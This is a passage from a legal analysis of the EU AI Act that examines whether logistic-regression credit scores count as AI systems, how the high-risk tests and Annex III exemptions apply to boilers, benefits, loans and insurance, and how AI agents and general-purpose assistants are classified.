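A bank might instead rely on the exclusion for simple prediction systems. Logistic regression is arguably a "basic statistical learning rule", but the Commission's examples are much simpler, mostly averages. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) tested several methods on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within a year. Predicting the average would give every applicant the same 15.2% risk, so it could not rank them and would score 0.5, the same as chance, on the scale used above for OxRec. Logistic regression scored 0.734 and a neural network 0.792.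 Logistic regression was closer to the network than to the average, which gives little support for grouping it with the Commission's baseline examples.

The narrow reading of paragraph 42 therefore fits the wording slightly better. The broad reading may be closer to what some in the Commission intended, but guidelines cannot exclude a system that Article 3(1) covers. Under the Act, a credit score with weights learned from loan records is more likely than not an AI system.

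The Commission notes in a footnote to paragraph 42 that systems already in use when the high-risk rules start to apply can benefit from the Act's transitional exemption until their design changes significantly. This may cover existing scorecards, but banks re-estimate the weights from time to time, and two authorities could disagree about whether doing so is a significant design change.

### The dispute inside the Commission

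Banks tried to keep regression techniques out of the Act from the start of negotiations on the law. Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *Inside the financial sector's uphill battle to escape the EU's AI Act* (MLex news service, 5 December 2024) that the Commission had told the member states' representatives that it considered these techniques to be AI.

Two months later, on 5 February 2025, Bertuzzi's *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU’s definition of AI system* (2025) attributed a delay in the guidelines to a dispute between Commission departments over whether the law should cover logistic regression. The published part of the article does not identify the departments. The guidelines came out the next day, and Bertuzzi's *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU’s definition of AI system* (2025) summarised them as excluding systems based on logistic regression.

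The sequence of events makes it plausible that paragraph 42 is a compromise. A last-minute dispute about credit scoring would explain why regression appears in a passage otherwise about speeding up calculations. Such a dispute would also support the broad reading, since hardly anyone had lobbied about software that accelerates regression. But if the departments still disagreed when they settled the text, the Commission had no single intention for an authority to find.

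### How lenders and insurers read the guidelines

Lenders welcomed the guidelines but have interpreted them inconsistently. The Association of German Banks (2025), which represents private banks, wrote in July 2025 that the Commission had clarified that the regression used in credit checks is not AI. In the same paper, it conceded that regression has a "very limited capacity to 'learn'", and argued that the method is reproducible and poses none of the risks that the Act addresses. These are better arguments for exempting regression from the high-risk duties than for classifying it as non-AI, because neither Article 3(1) nor recital 12 makes an exception for methods that learn only a little.

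Leaseurope, which represents leasing and rental companies, was more cautious. In its October 2025 statement, *Artificial Intelligence*, Leaseurope credits itself and other financial lobbies with helping to move the Commission towards a narrower definition, but considers the status of long-established statistical models still open to interpretation. It calls logistic regression "rule-based" and stresses that such models do not evolve after deployment. Neither point settles the matter, because the rules in a trained scorecard come partly from data and an AI system need not change after deployment.

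The German Banking Industry Committee, the joint body of the country's five banking associations, published two papers in 2026 that are hard to reconcile. On 23 February, in *Comments on the European Commission’s proposal from 19 November 2025* (2026), it complained that the guidelines do not make clear whether the exclusion of regression applies only to the optimisation of traditional processes or also to classification, forecasting and scoring. That is the difference between the narrow and broad readings. The committee warned that national supervisors might diverge as a result.

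Two months later, the German Banking Industry Committee's *Key Considerations for the Implementation of the AI Act* (2026) described the same guidelines as explicitly placing regression outside the Act. It now argued that the only uncertainty was whether the Commission would stand by them. The committee, writing for a financial and insurance industry of about 2,500 companies, feared that the AI Office might extend the definition to common statistical methods. Doing so would return the AI Office to the position that Bertuzzi reported in December 2024.

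In the April paper, the committee also refers to "interpretative difficulties of some national supervisory authorities", but it does not name the authorities, quote them or describe a case. This is a lobby group's account of disagreement among supervisors, given to support its request for a favourable ruling. It may well be accurate, but it does not show that any particular authority treats regression as AI.

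The committee would classify the whole system instead of the method. A stand-alone regression with stable inputs such as income, debt ratio and payment history would fall outside the definition. The same regression could be part of an AI system if other components choose or create its inputs, or if the bank regularly retrains it as part of a "learning risk logic". Suppose a neural network condenses a year of account transactions into 50 indicators, and a logistic regression combines them into a score. The last step is as transparent as any scorecard, but the network largely determines what the score measures. An authority that accepted the broad reading of paragraph 42 could still call this system AI.

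The committee's proposal works poorly for simpler cases. It treats data-driven changes to the weights of variables as a sign of AI, yet an ordinary regression also gets its weights from data. The committee can exclude the stand-alone scorecard only by ignoring how developers built it. It also lists classical expert systems as non-AI, although the Commission names expert systems among the techniques that enable inference.

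Insurers have a related problem with generalised linear models, which include linear and logistic regression, and with generalised additive models, a wider family that allows curved relationships. The Actuarial Association of Europe interprets the Commission's guidelines as already excluding generalised linear models (*The AAE supports EIOPA’s call to clarify the application*, 2026). But in June the German actuarial association, DAV (2026), found that "considerable scope for interpretation remains open", in particular for linear and logistic regression. By 14 July the European association was asking the Commission to confirm that both families, and even mortality tables, fall outside the definition (Hadjistyllis, *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems*, 2026).

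### What the financial supervisors want

In an opinion of 13 March on the proposed Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Central Bank (2026), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, asked for generalised linear models to be expressly excluded from the high-risk category when lenders use them for credit scoring. It considers these models inherently interpretable because a small and stable set of parameters fully explains how they work. It limited the request to stand-alone models, since a regression inside a more complex AI system would require assessing the whole system.

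The Central Bank suggested amending Annex III and clarifying the definition guidelines, and cited paragraph 42 as a place for the clarification. It did not argue that regression is not AI. If it had thought that paragraph 42 clearly excluded credit scores, it would have had little reason to ask for a clarification. Its opinion is therefore evidence that the exclusion is uncertain, even though the opinion supports the outcome banks want.

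The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) made a similar request for life and health insurance in April 2026. Its *Letter to EU institutions on AI Act and EU Insurance legislation* (2026) proposed new wording for Annex III, which is reproduced in *EIOPA – proposte di modifica all’AI Act* (Faccendini, Tenaglia and colleagues, 2026). The wording would exempt "AI systems relying solely on generalised linear models", along with generalised additive models, under human supervision. This counts against the view that these models are outside the definition of an AI system, since software needs an exception from the high-risk list only if it would otherwise be on it.

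EIOPA would have preferred to settle the definition too. According to MLex's *Insurers seek to exclude their risk-assessment models from EU’s AI Act* (2026), it argued that the linear models insurers have used since the 1980s are not autonomous and so should fall outside the Act. This conflicts with the Commission's low threshold for autonomy, because a formula that calculates a score by itself meets that threshold.

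The European Parliament and Council reached a provisional agreement on the Omnibus on 7 May 2026. On 10 July, EIOPA wrote to the Commission about the same models again (*Letter and technical annex on the exclusion of GLMs and GAMs*, 2026), which suggests the agreement had not resolved the issue.

The European Banking Authority, which coordinates banking rules across the EU, has compared the Act with existing banking law. According to the German Banking Industry Committee, the Authority's November 2025 analysis found significant overlaps. These overlaps support the argument that a second set of duties would add little for banks, but they do not show whether a regression infers.

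None of these three bodies will normally decide whether an individual bank has classified its score correctly. The Central Bank notes that enforcing the AI Act is outside its mandate. In Germany the task falls to BaFin, the national financial supervisor. According to Fiedler (2026), *KI verlässt das Innovationslabor*, the German implementing law gives BaFin new duties for AI in banks and insurers. BaFin's published terminology could support either answer. A BaFin glossary that predates the Act calls linear and logistic regression "a classic statistical methodology", but it also defines machine learning very broadly, as giving computers the ability to learn from data and experience. BaFin's later guidance on the use of AI adopts the Act's definition, according to PayTechLaw's *AI in the financial sector*, so the answer again depends on Article 3(1).

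The Dutch inspectorate classified OxRec as AI because its weights were derived statistically. A financial supervisor that applied the same reasoning would also classify a trained credit scorecard as AI, but it does not have to follow the inspectorate, which does not supervise banks.

Even within one bank, two authorities can supervise a regression. Banks' internal models for calculating capital requirements are not high-risk under the Act, but EU banking law expects them to play an essential role in approving loans. The Central Bank warns that the banking supervisor and the market surveillance authority may examine closely linked models at different times and give conflicting guidance. It adds that sharing information better would not completely solve this.

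The supervisors' case rests heavily on transparency, but Alcarva's results show that a transparent model can still produce unequal outcomes. The logistic regression did not use sensitive characteristics, and anyone could have inspected its weights. Even so, its disparate-impact ratio was 0.67, meaning that applicants from a marginalised group received a favourable result only about two-thirds as often as others. The neural network's ratio was worse, at 0.58, so the supervisors are right that complexity can increase the risk, but the simpler model did not remove it. Reweighing the training data raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered ranking accuracy by only 1.1 points on a 100-point scale. The high-risk duties are meant to encourage this kind of testing and correction. The study therefore weakens the claim that including regression would achieve almost nothing, though it does not address whether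 regression meets the legal definition.

### An automated decision, whether or not it is AI

Applicants keep some protection even if a court accepts the broad reading. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It applies whether or not the processing involves AI.

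The Court of Justice applied this rule to credit scores on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from the agency. When the applicant asked for details, SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

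The Court rejected that division of roles. It ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, there would be a gap in protection. The agency could refuse to explain the logic because it had made no decision, and the lender usually could not explain it because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

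The agency had used mathematical and statistical methods, and the Court did not need to decide whether they amounted to AI. Article 22 would therefore apply equally to the bank's trained formula and the loan officer's handwritten copy. If a credit agency used either one to produce the 0.40 in the example, and a lender refused almost everyone above 0.30, the agency would be making an automated decision. It would need one of the grounds the GDPR allows: necessity for a contract with the applicant, authorisation by law, or explicit consent. If it relied on the contract or on consent, the applicant would have the right to obtain human intervention, to give their own view and to contest the result.

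How the lender uses a trained score can change whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies, but not whether the score is an AI system under the AI Act, which depends on how its developers built it. If the lender's staff examine payslips, speak to applicants and often depart from the score, the lender may not draw strongly on it, and Article 22 may not apply. Conversely, a lender that automatically refuses applicants using the loan officer's handwritten formula must comply with Article 22, but the AI Act does not require a conformity assessment or registration.

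## Where does the high-risk test allow two answers?

A system can qualify as high-risk by either of two routes. Article 6(1) covers regulated products, such as lifts, toys and gas boilers, and Article 6(2) covers the uses in Annex III. Only the Article 6(2) route has an exemption.

The European Commission published its draft guidelines before the Digital Omnibus on AI added three paragraphs to Article 6. All three concern regulated products, and the exemption in Article 6(3) kept its original wording.

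### When is AI a safety component?

Under the product route, an AI system is high-risk if it is itself a regulated product or a safety component of one, and if EU safety law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale.

Under Article 3(14), a component can qualify as a safety component by its function or by the consequences of its failure. It qualifies by function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, as with a camera system that stops an industrial robot when somebody steps into its path. The provider has considerable control over this test because it defines the intended purpose. It has less control over the second test, under which a component qualifies if its failure endangers people or property. The European Commission applies that test by looking mainly at the system's architecture and the ways it can fail.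 An AI system that times a lift's doors may exist only to move passengers efficiently, but a malfunction could injure someone. A music recommender in a toy meets neither test.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) states in its recitals that the old definition was unclear and risked making too many systems high-risk, so legislators added a definition of "safety function". The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official text, including two new paragraphs on the subject. Under Article 6(1a), AI that serves only non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, convenience and similar functions is not a safety component. Article 6(1b) overrides that exclusion if the AI's failure "would endanger health and safety".

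Some product laws define "safety component" in their own way, but the Commission considers only the AI Act's definition relevant here. An assessor who uses the definition from machinery law could therefore reach a different answer about the same part.

### Two boilers with the same software

One of the Commission's examples is AI that optimises combustion in household gas appliances. Although its purpose is efficiency rather than safety, it is a safety component if the appliance's design means that its failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or a fire. AI that only optimises heating schedules is not a safety component if its failure would cause nothing worse than discomfort or higher bills. The amended Act leads to the same results. Article 6(1a) would exclude both systems as performance optimisation, but Article 6(1b) would include the one whose failure is dangerous again.

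It is less clear how likely the danger has to be. Suppose a manufacturer puts the same optimiser into two boilers to adjust how much air mixes with the gas. Too little air produces carbon monoxide. Boiler A has a separate sensor that closes the gas valve when carbon monoxide rises, and boiler B does not. In boiler B, a bad setting can poison the household, so the optimiser is clearly a safety component. In boiler A, a bad setting would usually just leave the house cold, because the sensor would shut off the gas. One authority could conclude that the optimiser's failure would not endanger anyone. Another could conclude that it would, because the sensor can fail too.

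Article 6(1b) uses "would", whereas the Commission mostly writes "could". The Commission adds that a merely theoretical possibility of failure is not enough, but doesn't say how probable failure must be. "Would" suggests a higher threshold and is the Act's own wording, so the manufacturer of boiler A has the better argument, provided it can show that the sensor works independently of the optimiser.

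The test also allows two answers when a failure can damage only property. Suppose a faulty optimiser can crack the heat exchanger and flood the kitchen but cannot hurt anyone. Article 3(14) covers failures that endanger property, but Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety, so one authority could exclude the optimiser under Article 6(1a). Another could reply that software capable of flooding a house does not serve solely "non-safety related" purposes, so Article 6(1a) does not apply. The recitals support including the optimiser, because they mention harm to property when explaining what the definition in Article 3(14) should cover.

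Classification can also depend on who uses the system. The Commission expects most smart thermostats to fall outside the definition, but says some may be exceptions, particularly where children or vulnerable people are likely to use them. A company that sells thermostats to the general public can foresee that turning off the heating in January would inconvenience most households but endanger a frail 85-year-old.

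### Which products need an outside assessment?

EU product laws set out several assessment procedures. In the simplest, the manufacturer checks its own product. Most of the others involve a notified body. For some toys, machinery and radio equipment, the manufacturer may check its own product only if it follows harmonised (officially recognised) technical standards for all the relevant safety requirements.

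Read literally, Article 6(1) might not cover a toymaker that follows those standards, since the law does not require it to use a notified body. Identical toys from two companies could then be classified differently because the companies chose different procedures. The Commission rejects this reading, arguing that manufacturers cannot choose their risk category by choosing a procedure. It cites a recital to the same effect in the EU's 2025 toy safety law.

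The 2026 amendments largely settle the matter in the Commission's favour. Under the new Article 43(3), the manufacturer of a product with a high-risk safety component can still choose to check its own product. That rule would make little sense if the choice removed the product from the high-risk category. The manufacturer can do this only if it also follows standards or common specifications (substitute rules that the Commission can adopt) covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Manufacturers cannot yet rely on harmonised standards for this, because the only one so far covers a separate duty, quality management.

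Under the new Article 6(1c), an outside assessment does not count towards high-risk classification if a product needs it only because of risks other than those to health and safety, such as interference with radio signals. A smart thermostat could therefore be a safety component without being high-risk, because radio equipment law lets its manufacturer assess safety without a notified body. The exclusion does not apply if the interference affects health and safety, and authorities could disagree about whether it does for a smoke alarm that sends its warnings by radio. For medical software, the need for a notified body depends on its risk class under medical device law.

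Even when authorities agree that a product's AI is high-risk, the duties vary by sector. For cars and aircraft, only a few articles of the AI Act apply directly, and the main requirements must come through vehicle and aviation law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) also obliges the Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery law. For several other kinds of product, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where existing safety law already gives equal protection and the AI Act's duties can be reduced.

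### Which uses does Annex III cover?

Annex III is an exhaustive list of uses in eight areas. It covers a system if the system's intended purpose includes one of those uses, with or without human oversight. The hiring tool that ranks applicants is still a recruitment system even if a recruiter makes every final choice.

The provider sets a system's intended purpose in its own documents. But if those documents describe the system as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will presume that those uses are intended, particularly if they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

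The draft goes further than the Act's definition, which refers to the use that the provider has specified. The Commission acknowledges that foreseeable misuse is, by definition, outside the intended purpose. Suppose a company sells software for comparing contracts and never mentions recruitment, but an employer could also use it to compare CVs. Under the draft, the company's silence might make the software high-risk. An authority that followed Article 3(12) closely would find that the company had never specified recruitment as a use. The company has the better argument as long as it describes the software specifically. If it advertises the software for "any document", it has arguably specified CVs too.

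### The four conditions for an exemption

Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence decisions. To qualify, the system must meet at least one of four conditions. The examples below are from the Commission's draft.

| Condition | Can be exempt | Not exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Scoring or ranking the applications |
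| Improving finished human work | Converting a finished text into an accessible format | Replacing a finished plan with a substantially different one |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Comparing completed eligibility checks for quality control | Evaluating the recruiters who made the decisions |
| Preparatory task | Giving an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending a decision in the case |

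According to the Commission, a system that meets a condition for exemption does not have to pass a separate test of how risky it is. But the Commission also wants authorities to read the conditions narrowly, because the exemption removes protections for fundamental rights. It asks them to keep in mind that the system should not materially influence the decision, which makes influence part of every condition. An authority that asks only whether a task is procedural will exempt more systems than one that also asks how the task affects the result.

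Error-checking software could be classified either way. The Commission accepts flagging errors in finished work as an improvement, but it also wants improvements not to change people's rights or economic position, either directly or through later decisions based on the software's output. Errors worth flagging often affect what somebody receives. If the software notices that an official forgot to count a child, correcting the mistake raises the family's benefit. One authority could exempt the software because the official makes the correction, while another could refuse because the payment changes.

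A system that meets one of the conditions still doesn't qualify for the exemption if it profiles anyone. AI processing is always automated, so disputes will usually be about whether the system uses personal data and whether it aims to evaluate aspects of a person. Predicting people's reliability is profiling, but sorting them by age or height may not be. The person profiled need not be the applicant. For example, the Commission would deny the exemption to software that checks hiring decisions for inconsistencies if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

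The profiling rule raises doubts about one of the Act's own examples. Recital 53 mentions software that detects anomalies in a teacher's grading as a system that could be exempt, but profiling can include evaluating work performance. A report that twelve essays received unusually low marks is about the marks, but if one teacher marked them all, the head teacher will learn much the same from it as from a report that the teacher is too strict. The Commission distinguishes such cases by purpose, and accepts software that checks the quality of decisions as long as it does not evaluate staff performance. An authority would need to see what the software reports and what the provider suggests doing with it.

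To use the exemption, a provider must document the system's purpose, why it falls under Annex III, which exemption condition it meets and why it does no profiling. A provider that concludes Annex III does not cover the system needs neither this assessment nor a database entry. In the Commission's examples, software that sends benefit applications to the right office is outside Annex III, while software that translates them is inside but exempt. Neither evaluates the applications, and a provider would have an incentive to present its product as outside Annex III. Authorities can find claimed exemptions in the database and review them under Article 80.

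### Summarising a medical file

The Commission would exempt AI that summarises medical reports for an official deciding on healthcare benefits. Evaluating eligibility for such benefits is an Annex III use, but the Commission regards summarising as a narrow procedural and preparatory task. It assumes that the software only summarises and that the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. By contrast, it regards labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" as a value judgement, which rules out the exemption for a narrow procedural task.

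The two tasks are hard to separate because summarising requires deciding what is useful. Suppose the software reduces a 60-page file to one page, keeping a surgeon's remark that an operation went well but leaving out a physiotherapist's note that the patient cannot climb stairs. The official may never see the note, even though the software did not label it "less useful". In a similar example about visa applications, the Commission allows the exemption only if the software does not filter out or hide documents, and leaving a paragraph out of a summary can have the same effect as hiding a document.

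The summary has little influence if the official reads all 60 pages, but the decision may depend on it if the official reads nothing else. The provider has to classify the software before selling it, without knowing how carefully officials will read. It can instruct them to check the reports. Some authorities may accept that, but others may doubt that a provider advertising shorter reading times expects officials to read everything.

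The Commission does not discuss profiling in this example, although profiling can include evaluating a person's health. Software that repeats a doctor's finding makes no evaluation of its own. But if it compares three blood tests and writes "condition improving" when no doctor has said so, it has evaluated the patient's health. A language model could do both in one summary.

In its examples, the Commission exempts a chatbot that tells an official a claimant's age, but treats one that answers legal questions about the claimant's eligibility as high-risk. By the same reasoning, there is a good case for exempting a summary that quotes the reports and links to the passages, but not software that draws its own conclusions about the patient.

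### Credit scores, loan prices and fraud

Point 5(b) of Annex III covers AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness or establishes their credit score. The Commission concludes that AI which only sets the price of a loan is outside this entry, even if it uses a credit score. A system that does both the credit evaluation and the pricing in an integrated process is high-risk. Point 5(c) supports the Commission's conclusion about pricing because it mentions both risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, so the legislators could have mentioned loan pricing too.

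But a price can contain a credit score. Suppose a bank expects to lose half of a loan if the borrower defaults, and charges 5% interest plus half of the borrower's probability of default. The two applicants from the earlier credit formula, with probabilities of 18% and 40%, would pay 14% and 25% interest. Anyone who knows the rule can recover the second applicant's score from the price, since (25 − 5) ÷ 0.5 = 40.

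If the pricing software calculates the 40% itself, it evaluates creditworthiness and is high-risk. If it receives the figure from a separate scoring system, only the scoring system is high-risk. The borrower pays 25% in both cases. Under the Commission's approach, whether a bank has one system or two is decided case by case, based on the components, their functions and how they connect. The Commission also warns providers against splitting a system to avoid the high-risk category, and it applies the same principle to AI agents working together. An authority could therefore treat two modules as one system if a company designed them to decide loan applications jointly. The bank could answer that the Commission expressly allows pricing software to use a credit score.

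The Commission would treat a bank's capital model as high-risk if it also scores loan applicants, but not if it only exchanges data with a separate scoring system. Existing credit-scoring systems have a transitional exemption that ends when their design changes significantly. To decide whether an update such as re-estimating the weights is significant, the Commission would consult banking law's definition of a material model change, which gives authorities a common reference.

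Classification can also depend on the type of loan. The Commission limits point 5(b) to essential private services, and considers travel loans and premium credit cards non-essential. The heading of point 5 and recital 58 support this limit, but point 5(b) refers to creditworthiness without distinguishing between loans. An authority that gave priority to the wording of point 5(b) could classify a scoring system for travel loans as high-risk. This will matter only to specialised lenders, because a system that also assesses people for mortgages is high-risk on either reading.

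Similar fraud-detection software can be classified differently depending on where an organisation uses it. AI that looks for forged payslips in loan applications is outside point 5(b), which exempts financial fraud detection. AI that flags suspicious claims for sickness benefit is high-risk in the Commission's view, because a flag can delay or block the payment. The council's points table for benefit fraud would probably be high-risk for the same reason, if it is AI at all. Point 5(c) has no fraud exception, so an insurer's fraud detector is outside that point only if it is separate from the system that assesses risk or sets prices. The Commission also writes that recital 58 generally keeps fraud detection out of the high-risk category, which is hard to reconcile with its own example about benefits.

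### A self-employed borrower

Suppose an electrician who is a sole trader applies for a loan to buy a van, and the lender's AI scores her using only her invoices, turnover and payments to suppliers. The Commission accepts that sole traders are natural persons even in their commercial activity. But it considers that a system scoring the owner of an unincorporated business does not evaluate a natural person if it uses only business data.

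The practical argument for this exception is that the lender does not look into the electrician's private life and can treat her like a one-person company with identical accounts. But legally she and her business are the same person, so she signs the contract and owes the money. The Commission itself defines creditworthiness as a person's ability and willingness to meet their obligations, and the invoices are evidence of her ability.

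The Commission uses a different criterion for company owners. If an owner personally backs a loan to the company, it places the assessment of the owner's creditworthiness outside point 5(b), because the company is the main beneficiary. The two criteria give opposite answers:

| Case | Judged by whose data the AI uses | Judged by who benefits from the loan |
|---|---|---|
| Electrician scored on business data | Not high-risk | High-risk |
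| Company owner scored on personal finances | High-risk | Not high-risk |

The Commission concludes that neither case is high-risk, but it uses the first criterion for the electrician and the second for the company owner. An authority that applied either criterion to both cases would classify one of them as high-risk. The test in Annex III is only whether the AI evaluates a natural person's creditworthiness, which favours treating both as high-risk. The data criterion is also hard to apply if the electrician pays her rent and her suppliers from the same account.

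### Is the draft too broad or too narrow?

SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's analysis, concludes that the Commission's guidelines "significantly broaden the practical scope" of the high-risk rules. The presumption about intended purpose and the narrow reading of the exemption support that criticism. The credit examples, however, would narrow the scope, since the Commission would leave out travel loans, company owners and some sole traders, although point 5(b) mentions none of these exceptions.

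The draft does not answer the actuaries' request to confirm that mortality tables are not AI. The Commission gives the example of a high-risk AI system that uses such tables to estimate each life insurance applicant's probability of death, but it assumes that the system is AI.

Guidelines also could not grant the exception that EIOPA requested, because only a legal amendment can change Annex III. The Commission can add, change or remove uses by delegated act, under conditions set in the Act, and can change the conditions for the exemption. But according to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission concluded in its first annual review, on 22 May 2026, that Annex III needed no immediate changes.

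The draft may be too narrow for people who depend on these decisions. The Commission places AI that checks health insurance claims outside point 5(c), even if it determines whether a claim is valid or how much the insurer pays. Software used to refuse a claim for surgery would therefore not be high-risk, although software used to set the premium for that cover would be. The Commission reasons that handling a claim under an existing policy is different from assessing risk or setting a price, and the wording of point 5(c) supports this distinction. However, the draft also defines risk assessment as including decisions on whether to "deliver" insurance services, and the heading of point 5 covers the "enjoyment" of services as well as access to them. An authority could cite both passages to argue that AI used to refuse claims is high-risk.

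### Does the answer depend on national law?

In paragraph 67 of the draft, the Commission writes that classification under Annex III will have the same effect in all member states, without affecting national powers in areas such as education. In paragraph 316, it writes that the notion of health and life insurance "may differ across Member States". If each country's notion determined what point 5(c) covers, the same pricing system could be high-risk in Austria but not in Portugal.

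The two paragraphs are compatible if countries differ only in how they name and categorise insurance, while EU law determines what point 5(c) covers. The rest of paragraph 316 supports this reading, because the Commission refers there to the classes of insurance in Solvency II, the EU directive on insurers, and includes the life insurance classes as well as accident and sickness insurance. Point 5(c) does not refer to national law, and non-binding guidelines cannot add such a reference. An authority that relied on a purely national definition would probably be making a legal error.

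Solvency II does not settle every case. The Commission includes personal pensions if they significantly affect people's livelihood in old age, but excludes insurance-based investment products, whose value depends on financial markets. A policy that invests monthly contributions in shares and pays out at retirement seems to fit both descriptions. The Commission also excludes car insurance but includes accident insurance, so authorities could disagree about a car policy with accident cover for the driver. It does say that a system used for life or health insurance can be high-risk even if it also serves other kinds of insurance, which favours classifying a system that prices the accident cover as high-risk.

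Other parts of Annex III do refer to national law. The entries on biometrics, law enforcement and migration apply to AI "in so far as" EU or national law permits its use. The Commission takes these words as a reminder that a high-risk system may still be unlawful. Read literally, they could mean that a use banned by national law is not on the list. That would rarely matter in the country with the ban, where the police could not use the system anyway. But a provider based there might cite the ban to argue that its system was not high-risk when sold elsewhere, a result the Commission's reading avoids.

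National law has a more direct effect on AI that dispatches emergency services, which point 5(d) covers. The Commission notes that each member state's legislation determines which organisations count as emergency first response services. Suppose one country includes volunteer mountain rescue teams and another does not. Software intended only to dispatch such teams could then be high-risk in the first country but not the second, and both authorities would be applying the Act correctly.

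## How are AI agents and products built on general-purpose models classified?

Before anyone can decide whether a system is high-risk, they have to decide where it begins and ends. This is usually obvious for a credit scorecard, but much less so when one company supplies a model, a second adds software to it and a third chooses what to use it for.

Developers can build many products on a general-purpose model, such as a large language model. A wrapper is software that adds instructions, data and tools to somebody else's model. For example, a travel company's chatbot might pass each question to a licensed model along with the company's timetables. An agent plans and carries out a series of steps towards a goal with little human involvement, using tools such as a browser or an email account. Many agents are also wrappers.

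The AI Act gives no legal meaning to "agent" or "product". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that legislators deliberately chose to regulate AI systems whatever their design, and that agents meet every element of the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1). *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that most agents meet this definition. Disputes about agents are therefore mainly about whether they are high-risk and which company is the provider.

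### Model, component or workflow

A model by itself cannot be high-risk, because Article 6 applies only to AI systems. The model becomes part of a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. The model's maker has separate duties, including technical documentation and a summary of the training data. If another company builds an agent on the model, the model and the agent are regulated separately, and each has its own provider.

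An agent's design is a poor guide to its classification. Nannini and colleagues compared nine common kinds of agent, from coding tools to clinical assistants, and found that most have the same basic design, a language model that calls tools. An agent that screens CVs is high-risk, while one that summarises meeting notes only has to meet transparency duties. In their analysis, the duties depend on the agent's field, what it does and whose rights its actions affect.

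Parts of the same agent can also be classified differently if an authority assesses them separately. In paragraph 75 of its draft guidelines on high-risk classification, the European Commission therefore treats several AI systems as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs "materially influence an individual decision". It applies the same rule to agents whose linked actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. A module then loses the exemption it would have on its own under Article 6(3). Paragraph 76 preserves the exemption for procedural or preparatory functions that are "genuinely separable" and do not feed into outputs that materially influence the case.

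In paragraph 90, the Commission restates the rule more broadly, denying the exemption to a system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without requiring any influence on a decision. Read literally, this would make an agent that only schedules job interviews high-risk, although the Commission elsewhere exempts interview-scheduling software that uses calendars and sends reminders. Paragraph 90 seems to be a loose summary of paragraph 75, but the paragraph it cites for the rule is about evaluating natural persons. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), a law firm's analysis, also describes the exemption as unavailable only where the combined system materially influences a decision. That is the better reading, but an authority relying only on paragraph 90 could reach the opposite result.

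### Does "usable for anything" include high-risk uses?

The presumption about broadly described products in paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft affects general assistants more than any other software, because high-risk uses are nearly always feasible and foreseeable for a capable assistant. An assistant that can write a birthday invitation can also compare CVs and estimate whether a borrower will repay.

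A maker that wants to avoid the presumption must limit the product's uses consistently in its instructions, contracts, usage policy, sales material and technical documentation. Lawyers disagree about how strict this is. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that a general-purpose system will be high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all relevant materials. They also think a disclaimer fails if those materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. Under the Commission's draft, a disclaimer fails only if the rest of the presentation provides for or promotes the excluded use. If an assistant could rank job applicants, but its maker excludes recruitment and never suggests it, the assistant might therefore be high-risk on Gardhouse and colleagues' reading but not on the Commission's wording. Freshfields writes only that the purpose of general-purpose systems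 "may potentially" include high-risk uses.

Companies that sell general assistants can object that paragraph 12 would make almost all of their products high-risk. A maker might have to manage the risks of hiring, lending and asylum decisions even if nearly all its customers use the assistant to write emails. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper that introduces a safety benchmark for agents, goes further and argues that the rule on combined systems could bring all general-purpose models into the high-risk category. In its example, an employee uses a general agent to filter job applications, and the agent's maker takes on the duties of a provider of a high-risk system.

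That argument is too broad because models are not AI systems, and paragraph 75 covers linked actions only if they serve an intended high-risk purpose. An employee's decision to use the agent to filter applications does not show that its maker intended this use.

The narrower objection, to paragraph 12, is harder to dismiss. The Commission's answer is that the paragraph lets a maker limit what its product is for. Without paragraph 12, a company could sell thousands of subscriptions to recruiters and avoid the high-risk duties by never mentioning recruitment. Gardhouse and colleagues welcome the draft as "much-needed clarity" because it had been unsettled whether authorities could look beyond a provider's description to how customers use an agent.

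But the Act partly supports the companies. Article 25 refers to general-purpose AI systems that are not high-risk when sold but become high-risk because somebody else changes their purpose. If every broadly usable assistant were high-risk from the start, that part of Article 25 would apply mainly to assistants whose makers had carefully excluded high-risk uses. The Commission itself writes in a footnote that software for evaluating tenders is not high-risk just because it is "theoretically capable" of evaluating a self-employed person's offer.

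Article 75(2) does not make a general-purpose system high-risk just because it can be used for a high-risk purpose, though an authority could cite it to argue this. The provision covers general-purpose systems that deployers can use directly for at least one high-risk purpose. If national authorities have sufficient reason to consider such a system non-compliant, they must evaluate it with the AI Office. This shows that legislators thought capability mattered for supervision. The Act therefore supports classifying an assistant as high-risk when its maker promotes or clearly invites a listed use, but gives much weaker support when the maker has said nothing about such uses.

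### How a customer becomes the provider

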